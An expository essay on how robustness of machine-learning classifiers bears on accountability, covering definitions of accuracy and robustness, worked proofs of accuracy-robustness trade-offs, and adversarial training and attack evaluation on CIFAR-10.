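# Robustness as a route to accountability for machine-learning classifiers, and its relation to verification

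## What accountability, accuracy and robustness mean for a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of skin lesions into "melanoma" or "benign", or loan applications into "approve" or "refuse". In machine learning, an algorithm fits the sorting rule to a large set of examples marked with the right answer, or label, instead of a person writing the rule by hand. The resulting rule, often a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, is usually too complicated for anyone to understand, so when it gets a case wrong, it is hard to tell whether a person was also at fault.

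A change to an image too slight for a person to see may change the class that a classifier assigns to it. Research on robustness tries to build classifiers whose output provably, or at least measurably, stays the same when the input changes a little. Some of its appeal is moral as well as technical, because when a developer states in advance how a classifier will behave, other people can hold the developer to that statement.

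### An actor and a forum

In everyday use, "accountability" covers almost anything good about an institution. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning for studying the European Union. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

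Giving an account differs from releasing information as a favour because consequences are possible, even if none follow. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, since no particular body has to examine what an actor publishes. A company that posts its classifier's test results on a website is transparent, but it becomes accountable when somebody with standing can question it about those results and its answer can have consequences for the company.

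Eleven years earlier, in 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had warned that computers were eroding accountability. She started from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. She named four barriers that hide the cause or the fault. *Many hands* means that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can trace a harm to one of them. *"Bugs"* means that developers dismiss errors as a natural hazard of programming. *Computer as scapegoat* means that people blame the machine and stop looking for the person responsible. *Ownership without liability* means claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, typically in licence terms that users click through.

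Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, combine the two strands and apply them to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They take from Bovens four questions that any arrangement has to settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Moral philosophy helps answer them. People who caused harm through faulty action are candidates for the role of actor, and people who suffered it, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. The barriers make these questions hard to answer in practice. A hospital's skin-cancer classifier may combine a network that one company trained for general use, images that a university collected and a decision threshold that another firm chose, and a patient with a missed melanoma has no way of knowing which of them to ask.

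The classifier itself is not on that list. Cooper and colleagues object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because an algorithm has no moral agency and so cannot bear moral responsibility, and because the phrase shifts the burden away from developers, owners and operators. Nissenbaum draws a comparison with a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting without intending anything. *Follow the Norm* (2026) makes the same point about current AI systems and adds that their increasingly human manner encourages users to treat them as accountable persons.

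There is some disagreement about whether an AI system can itself be accountable. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks what it would take for an autonomous software agent to participate in accountability relations, on the ground that accountability exists to promote learning and better behaviour as well as to assign blame. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, often writes of the AI as the agent, but in the mechanism the chapter proposes, the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party". The dispute matters little for classifiers, because a classifier cannot take a question, justify an answer or be deterred by a fine. Whatever is true of software agents, a person or an organisation answers for a classifier, and robustness can help only by changing what that person or organisation has to answer for.

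Cooper and colleagues think robustness does help accountability. They define robustness broadly, as whether a model behaves as expected under likely, unlikely, anomalous or adversarial conditions. Anyone who designs or tests for robustness has to define those expectations rigorously, and other people can then identify deviations from them. This claim is modest and plausible. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing recommender systems, observes that an accountability relation needs an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority. A stated robustness requirement supplies a standard but not a forum, and Cooper and colleagues concede that technical claims of robustness don't settle when anyone ought to remedy a deviation. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) goes further and treats test results as part of the account itself,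 as evidence that the actor deploying a system owes to a forum in Bovens's sense.

### Average accuracy and the expected error

The barrier on which robustness bears most directly is "bugs". Cooper and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical classifier that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, and the figure needs a definition before the example can do its work. Write h for the classifier, x for an input and y for its true label, and let D be the distribution from which cases come. Average accuracy is

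Pr[h(x) = y], for (x, y) drawn at random from D.

Developers can't observe all of D, so they estimate this probability from test images not used in training. Suppose h labels 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly. The estimate is 0.94, and its standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or about 0.0024. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 93.5% to 94.5%. Applying this interval to the clinic's patients assumes that the test images are independent draws from D and that the patients come from D as well.

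Before anyone has looked at a patient's image, 94% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that h will label it correctly. But the interval can't tell us whether h has labelled that particular image correctly. It also doesn't show which patients are affected by the errors. If 500 of the 10,000 images show melanomas, a classifier that misses all of them and raises 100 false alarms still has an accuracy of exactly 94%. Real systems are less extreme but can have the same problem. *MEL-IA* describes a hospital system for classifying skin lesions that reached an overall accuracy of 0.84 on an outside set of images while missing 40% of the melanomas.

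If the hypothetical classifier performs as promised once in use, about six patients in every hundred will get a wrong answer. When one of them complains, the developers can reply that they expected errors at this rate. They are right about the rate, but the same reply applies to every error, whether the cause was a lesion that no expert could have judged, a careless choice of training images or a badly set threshold.

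Cooper and colleagues make a related point about scapegoating. Once a system has a guaranteed bound on its error, people start to treat the margin as a fixed attribute of the system, even though somebody decided that it was good enough. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, the developers can still call the shortfall a "bug". Cooper and colleagues remark that an actor could switch back and forth between the two excuses.

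A classifier's observed accuracy can fall short of its expected accuracy. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested networks that distinguished melanomas from moles about as well as dermatologists did. On 101 lesions from a veterans' teledermatology service, a representative network had an expected accuracy of 90.7% and an observed accuracy of 77.2%. In a sample this small, chance could account for a gap of five or six points, but hardly for one of thirteen. The images came from a different setting than the training data, and an accuracy figure applies only to the distribution on which it was measured.

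### Perturbation sets and robust accuracy

A robustness requirement applies to the neighbourhood of an input x. Whoever writes the requirement chooses a perturbation set, which contains the changed versions of x on which the output must stay the same. Often this is a ball B(x, ε), which contains every x' within distance ε of x. The set depends on the choice of distance as well as on ε. Work on images commonly uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between two pictures in any single colour value. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, list 8/255 as a typical radius for small photographs. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this lets each colour value move up to 8 steps either way, independently of the others. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so its perturbation set holds up to 17^3072 pictures, a number with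 about 3,780 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies in the perturbation set of a correctly classified one. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) writes this as three conditions: h(x) = y, x' lies in the perturbation set of x, and h(x') ≠ h(x). The third condition uses the label of x as a stand-in for the true label of x'. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody group existing definitions by what they compare h(x') with: the output on x, the true label of x, or the true label of x'. They recommend the true label of x', because only that comparison guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually have no labels for perturbed points.

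All these definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and no change within the perturbation set alters the true class. The second assumption is reasonable for invisible changes to a photograph. It fails for a loan applicant whose income is just above a legal minimum, because a small drop in income changes the right answer, and a classifier that followed the rule perfectly would count as non-robust there.

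Robust accuracy puts the neighbourhood inside the probability:

Pr[h(x') = y for all x' in B(x, ε)], for (x, y) drawn at random from D.

Yang and colleagues call this quantity astuteness. Since x belongs to its own neighbourhood, robust accuracy can never exceed average accuracy. The two are equal at ε = 0, and robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. It is a worst-case measure within each neighbourhood, because one misclassified picture among the 17^3072 is enough for the input to count as a failure, but it is still an average across inputs. Suppose the 94% classifier has a robust accuracy of 60% on its 10,000 test images. It classifies 6,000 of them correctly along with everything in their neighbourhoods, classifies another 3,400 correctly although each has an adversarial example nearby, and gets 600 wrong. A new patient may belong to any of these groups. An actor who promises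 60% robust accuracy can call failures among the other 40% expected, just as the developers did with their 6%.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, measure average robustness around inputs drawn from the data distribution, rather than requiring a minimum radius of robustness at every possible input. They found that only a constant classifier, which gives the same output for every input, could meet that requirement. Any other classifier has a boundary between classes, and points close to it have neighbours on the other side.

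They also note that the two accuracies are measured differently. Average accuracy can be estimated by counting right answers on a test set, whereas robust accuracy requires evidence about every point in every ball. Wang and colleagues approximate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier and counting the inputs on which the attack fails. This tends to overestimate robust accuracy, since a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. A certificate, which is a proof or a statistical bound for one input, avoids this problem but misses some inputs that are robust.

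### Local robustness at one input

A classifier is locally robust at an input x0, with radius ε, if

h(x') = h(x0) for all x' in B(x0, ε).

This definition concerns a single input, which may be the photograph in dispute, and involves no probability or distribution. It also doesn't refer to the true label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always predicts one class is completely consistent, though its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. A program that outputs "benign" for every photograph is locally robust for every patient at every radius, but it misses every cancer. On the imagined test set with 500 melanomas in 10,000 images, its average accuracy and robust accuracy would both be 95%, so none of the usual figures would reveal this failure.

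A classifier's output can be hard to change even when a small change to the input is enough to produce an error. Diochnos and colleagues study rules on strings of bits that give "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires five particular bits to be 1, and the learned rule requires a hundred, including those five. Starting from a random string, one has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, so the rule is extremely robust by that measure. But flipping two or three bits is enough, on average, to reach a string that the learned rule gets wrong.

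The missing label is less of a problem for accountability than it seems, because a forum usually sits after the event, when a biopsy may well have settled what the lesion was. The forum then knows that the answer was wrong, and local robustness bears on whether the answer depended on an irrelevant detail. In tests by Young and colleagues, rotation, flipping and changes of brightness or contrast led to false positive or false negative predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. Of 79 lesions from the veterans' service with more than one photograph, 24 received inconsistent predictions across photographs. A review, *From Slide to Insight*, reports a 10% to 30% probability that a network changes its diagnosis across images of the same lesion.

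The perturbation sets in these tests consist of ordinary differences between photographs, which would matter more to a clinic than the small balls used in much of the theory. Suppose the developer had promised that rotating the picture would not change the output. A patient whose melanoma was missed because of the camera angle could then point to a breach of a stated expectation, and the developer could not excuse it by citing the 94%. This is the strongest form of Cooper and colleagues' claim. It depends on the developer having made that promise and on the perturbation set including the change that caused the error. It also does not help a patient whose melanoma the network labels "benign" from every angle.

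### Three senses of verification

A commitment of this kind is worth more if someone other than the developer can check it. Researchers use the word "verification" for several different checks. *Neural-network verification* means using an algorithm to prove or disprove that a trained network meets a specification, a precise statement of the conditions its outputs must satisfy for a set of inputs. *Output verification* means checking that a particular answer is correct, whatever model produced it. *PAC verification*, from "probably approximately correct", means checking that a model's average error is close to the best in its class, with help from a prover the checker does not trust.

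Local robustness is a standard specification for neural-network verification. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) mentions numerous tools for verifying it, many of which appear regularly in the VNN-COMP competition. Proving local robustness for the patient's photograph shows that the classifier's output is stable around that image, but not that the output is correct. The biopsy is a form of output verification, and it would be just as informative if the diagnosis had been chosen at random. PAC verification would show whether another classifier of the same kind could have done much better on average, not whether this patient's diagnosis was right. That matters for deciding fault, because it is harder to blame anyone for an error rate that no available classifier could improve on.

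## A worked problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

The defence that no classifier could have done better would also apply to a lack of robustness if the data allowed no classifier to be both accurate on ordinary inputs and stable under small changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a problem, simple enough to solve by hand, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. More data and better training do not remove the conflict. Past a certain point, a classifier can gain average accuracy only by losing robust accuracy, so somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

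### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p (0.95 in the running example) and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Given the label, the features are independent.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label with probability Φ(0.03), or only 51.2%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at ±0.03 but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√d = 0.01, so the mean lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is therefore right with probability Φ(3), about 99.9%, compared with 95% for one that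 uses only the strong feature.

Suppose an adversary may change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. In a case with label +1, the adversary subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from +0.03 to −0.03. The averaging classifier is then right with probability Φ(−3), about 0.1%. Each weak feature has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation, so the tampering would be very hard to spot in any one of them.

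A classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ doesn't have this weakness, because x₁ is either +1 or −1 and a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. Its average accuracy and robust accuracy are both 95% for every ε below 1.

Among 10,000 ordinary cases, the averaging classifier makes about 14 mistakes and the strong-feature classifier about 500. Choosing the robust strong-feature classifier therefore means accepting nearly 490 extra errors in return for protection against tampering. A forum can ask an actor to justify the choice between the two, even if the actor never noticed making it, because ordinary training makes it by default. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% average accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. If it is instead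 trained against the worst permitted shift, it puts no weight on the weak features and scores p on both measures.

### A cap that applies to every classifier

A cleverer rule might be expected to combine the strengths of the two simple ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that there is a limit to this. If a classifier's average accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for any ε of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p).

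The proof uses the fact that shifted cases of one class look exactly like unshifted cases of the other. Let u be the classifier's error rate on ordinary cases whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its average error on ordinary cases is pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ.

Consider a positive case with x₁ = +1 after the adversary has shifted the weak features by 2η. Their means are now −η. An untouched negative case whose strong feature happens to be wrong has the same distribution, so the classifier has no way to tell the two apart and outputs +1 equally often for both. That output is correct for the shifted positive case and an error for the negative one. The classifier is therefore right on shifted cases of this type exactly as often as it is wrong on their untouched lookalikes, which is a fraction v of the time. By the same reasoning,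 it is right a fraction u of the time on shifted cases whose strong feature is wrong. Its accuracy under the shift is

pv + (1 − p)u.

For this number to be high, v must be large, so the classifier must often follow the strong feature even where it misleads. Since (1 − p)v cannot exceed δ, v is at most δ/(1 − p). Putting the whole error allowance into v and setting u to zero gives pδ/(1 − p), and no other split does better when p is at least one half. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any one permitted shift, so it is also at most pδ/(1 − p).

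With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 95% average accuracy can have at most 95% robust accuracy, which the strong-feature rule achieves. Each extra percentage point of average accuracy lowers this limit by 19 points, to 76% at 96% average accuracy and 19% at 99%. The proof makes no assumption about the form of the classifier or the amount of training data, and the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

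An ideal statistician who saw only the features, and knew nothing of any tampering, would usually assign a shifted case to the other class, so one could object that it no longer belongs to its original class. Robust accuracy uses the original label by definition, and whether that is fair depends on why the features changed. A patient with melanoma still has it if somebody altered the readings, but if the patient's skin itself changed in 10,000 small ways, the statistician's label may be right.

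### Average error and the distance to an error

The averaging classifier fails because its boundary lies much closer to typical inputs than its low error rate suggests. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how error rate and distance are related. Take a correctly classified image x₀ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its values. Suppose the classifier's boundary is a plane at distance t from x₀, so that its errors fill the half-space on the far side. Noise parallel to the plane has no effect. The component perpendicular to it is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions, and an error occurs when that component exceeds t. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−t/σ), which gives

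t = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise in n dimensions is σ√n, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a small colour picture with 3,072 values. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is 38.8, almost 170 times the distance to the nearest error. If the shortest route to the boundary changes all the values equally, it changes each by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the noise typically changes each by about 0.1.

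A tester who adds this noise to the photograph will see an error about once in every hundred tries, but each error will be a visibly grainy picture about 38.8 from the original. No feasible number of random tests would find the error at 0.23. A random change of length 1 has a component in any given direction with a standard deviation of only about 1/388, or 0.0026, and crossing the boundary takes a component of 0.23, which is about 90 standard deviations. An attacker finds the error by computing which direction raises the classifier's loss fastest and moving that way.

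Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely the half-space formula fits networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on the larger ImageNet collection. For each test image, they compared the noise level that gave 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images fit the formula closely, but it is only a rough guide for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as miniature poodles. From that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle". A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an attack free to aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024. A developer who used noise tests and the formula to promise a safe radius of 0.2 around that picture would have overstated the radius by a factor of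 more than eight.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, applies to boundaries of any shape. If the error rate μ in the noise is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly. For half the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 to be at least 0.5 from any error, the error rate in that noise would have to be no more than about three in ten million. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of the same type for a simple high-dimensional dataset, linking the error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point.

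These results do not contradict the two-feature-type problem above, although they seem to imply that accuracy and robustness should rise together. As Ford and colleagues point out, their error rate refers to noisy images. A classifier can do very well on clean images and badly on noisy ones, and the average accuracy a developer reports usually refers to clean images.

### How many examples robust learning needs

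In some problems an accurate and robust classifier exists, but finding it takes more data than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes centred on θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. Each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ in every coordinate equal to a small constant times d^(1/4).

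One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and classifies a new input x' by the sign of w·x'. The class centres contribute θ·θ = d to this product. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their total is a small fraction of d. The error rate is therefore at most 1% with high probability.

An adversary who may move each coordinate by ε can move every coordinate against the sign of the matching entry of w, so that the changes add up rather than cancel. This lowers the product by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Since w consists mostly of noise of size d^(1/4), that sum is of order d^(5/4), which for large d exceeds the signal d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in w by a factor of √n, so the reduction falls below the signal once n passes roughly ε²√d.

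Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice, up to a constant, for a robust error of 1% at any ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm does appreciably better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. For a fixed ε, the gap grows with the square root of the dimension, which is about 388 for the photograph with 150,528 values.

But the gap depends on the type of data. In a variant where every feature is +1 or −1 and only weakly indicates the right class, linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. A classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 does not need the extra examples, because rounding removes small shifts. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness has been easier to achieve on that dataset.

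Two results from 2026 appear at first to contradict this. They bound the number of examples needed for robust learning in terms of the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Until then, the best general bound was exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved a linear bound for problems where some classifier in the class has no robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and extended it to problems where every classifier in the class makes some errors. Their bounds match those for ordinary learning up to a constant factor, whatever the perturbation sets.

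These bounds differ in that they have to hold for every distribution, including the hardest. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d, so the general bound is of order d with or without an adversary. In the Gaussian problem, ordinary learning is unusually easy and takes one example, whereas robust learning takes around √d, still well below the general bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri note this contrast. Their guarantee is also relative to the best robust classifier in the class, so in the problem with one strong feature it ensures only accuracy near 95% and does not resolve the conflict between robustness and average accuracy.

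The new bounds also don't apply to robust training as developers usually do it, which is to fit one classifier to the worst perturbations of the training examples. This method can fail even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Montasser instead trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The number of training runs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and he proves that in general no method built on such runs can avoid this growth.

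*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classes of classifiers for which robustness to all but a small share of perturbations takes no more training examples than ordinary learning, while robustness to every perturbation takes many more. Random noise tests check something close to the weaker property. But that property would still allow the error 0.23 away from the photograph, which is the error an attacker would look for.

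### Whether real data force the conflict

Yang and colleagues argue that image classification differs from the problem with one strong feature. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four collections to the nearest training image of a different class, and compared the smallest distances with the perturbation radii researchers typically use.

| Collection | Typical ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
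|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, every distance is more than 2ε. This separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each point to the class with the closest possible member. A change smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the output stays correct. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions have no outer limit. The cap also applies only when ε is at least twice the mean of a weak feature. Yang and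 colleagues conclude that the trade-off seen in neural networks comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic to the task.

The theorem is sound, but the measurements give it only limited support. Suppose 60,000 cases were drawn from the problem with 10,000 weak features. Two cases of opposite classes differ in each weak feature by a normal variable with standard deviation √2, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of these differences. Every such pair would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, which is 50 times the shift of 0.06. The sample would therefore pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the underlying distribution. In high dimensions, sampled cases lie far apart whether or not the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern samples and do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole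 distribution.

Human vision may be better evidence that the conflict is avoidable, since people still recognise a photograph after an invisible change. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the last few points of accuracy may depend on those features.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) clarifies which assumptions matter. It considers two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a perturbation whose Euclidean length is too short to cancel the mean. When the features are independent, the most accurate classifier gives feature i the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance of its noise. The most robust classifier gives it the weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the permitted perturbation.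 If the noise is equal in all directions, adding τ rescales every weight by the same factor, so the two classifiers coincide. If the informative features have different noise levels, the classifiers differ, and accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even with only two features. Suppose one has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Each alone is right 84% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights them 1 to 10 and reaches 92.1% accuracy, but a perturbation of length 0.51 cuts this to 1.4%. The best classifier against that perturbation (τ = 1) weights them about 5 to 1, and has 84.6% average accuracy and 69.1% robust accuracy. The second feature improves accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but weighting it heavily makes the classifier vulnerable to perturbation.

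Whether accuracy and robustness conflict also depends on the choice of distance. Under the ℓ∞ distance, equal noise no longer prevents a conflict, because a shift of ε in every feature wipes out those whose mean is below ε and only weakens the others. The weak features in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues have a mean of 0.03. The averaging classifier's robust accuracy would be 93.3% under a shift of 0.015, 50% under a shift of 0.03, and 0.1% under a shift of 0.06.

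Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for classifiers that can take any shape. They prove that the boundary of the best robust classifier stays within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the latter boundary is smooth. They mistakenly describe the earlier impossibility result as one about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the new theorem requires each class to have a continuous density and the two densities to cross cleanly at the boundary, and a strong feature that takes only +1 and −1 has no such density.

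A small distance between boundaries doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy. If the averaging classifier required an average above 0.03 instead of above zero, its boundary would move by only 0.03 in each feature, but it would misclassify half of all positive cases. With finite data, the result of Morris and colleagues requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C above 1.5. For pictures with d = 3,072 values and a radius ε of 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 examples.

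A developer cannot tell from any of these theorems whether a particular set of medical images or loan records forces the conflict. In practice, robust networks are still less accurate, and *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the gap has narrowed in recent models but remains substantial. A developer who blames this gap on the data is making a claim about the distribution, and a forum would be entitled to ask for evidence that a better training method could not have avoided it.

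## Networks trained against perturbations on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training, the usual way to make an image classifier robust, fits the network to the most damaging permitted version of each training image instead of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 is tiny by current standards, but researchers have published about a hundred defended networks for it and attacked one another's work, so readers can see from it how well claims of robustness hold up when outsiders test them.

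### Training on the worst permitted change

Write θ for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its loss, which is high when the network gives the true label y a low probability. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training instead aims for

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], for (x, y) drawn at random from D,

where S is the set of permitted changes. Mądry and colleagues let every colour value move by up to ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximisation searches for the version of the image that the network handles worst, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to handle that version better.

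If the largest loss around an image is small enough, no permitted change can fool the network there, so an exact solution would come with a guarantee. But the loss depends on 3,072 colour values and has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximate the maximum with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ].

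The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. With α = 2 and ε = 8, a value that was 100 in the photograph and is now 107 moves to 109, and the projection reduces it to 108. (The "descent" in the algorithm's name refers to the negative of the loss, which falls as the loss rises.) During training, the algorithm takes seven such steps for each image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

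To test whether PGD comes close to the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. The adversarially trained one gave these results:

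| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| One large gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". They released their code and invited other researchers to attack the CIFAR-10 network and a similar one for handwritten digits, so outsiders could try to refute their claim of robustness.

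### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The same network's accuracy under attack fell from 56.1% to 45.8% as the search grew stronger. Anybody can confirm a successful attack by running the picture it produces through the network, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no successful one exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy over the test images, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

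The last two rows of the table matter to an auditor who cannot see the weights and so cannot compute the gradient. The auditor can instead train a similar network, attack that, and try the resulting pictures on the real one. Here this method would have estimated robust accuracy at 64.2% or even 86.0% for a network whose robust accuracy on the test images is at most 45.8%. A developer can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is by withholding the weights.

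A gradient search also fails when the gradient carries no information. If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the network, a very small change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded picture. The gradient is then zero and PGD stays at its starting point, even though the network behind the rounding step may be as fragile as before.

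In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for this problem in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences that offered no proof but claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on uninformative gradients. To get past a step like rounding, Athalye and colleagues applied the step normally when computing the output, but treated it as leaving its input unchanged when computing the gradient. Against defences that altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

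These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four of the defences, taken alone, fell to 0% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues stayed within the perturbation sets that each defence's developers chose, so the original claims were wrong. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on uninformative gradients, and its accuracy under their attacks was 47%.

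Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a forum could look for in a developer's test report. One is a single-step attack that succeeds more often than a many-step one. Another is an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack could swap the photograph for a different one, so any failure points to a faulty attack.

### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

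In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that maximize different loss functions, one looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and one searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that when Croce and Hein applied the suite to more than 50 defended networks, accuracy was lower than the networks' developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

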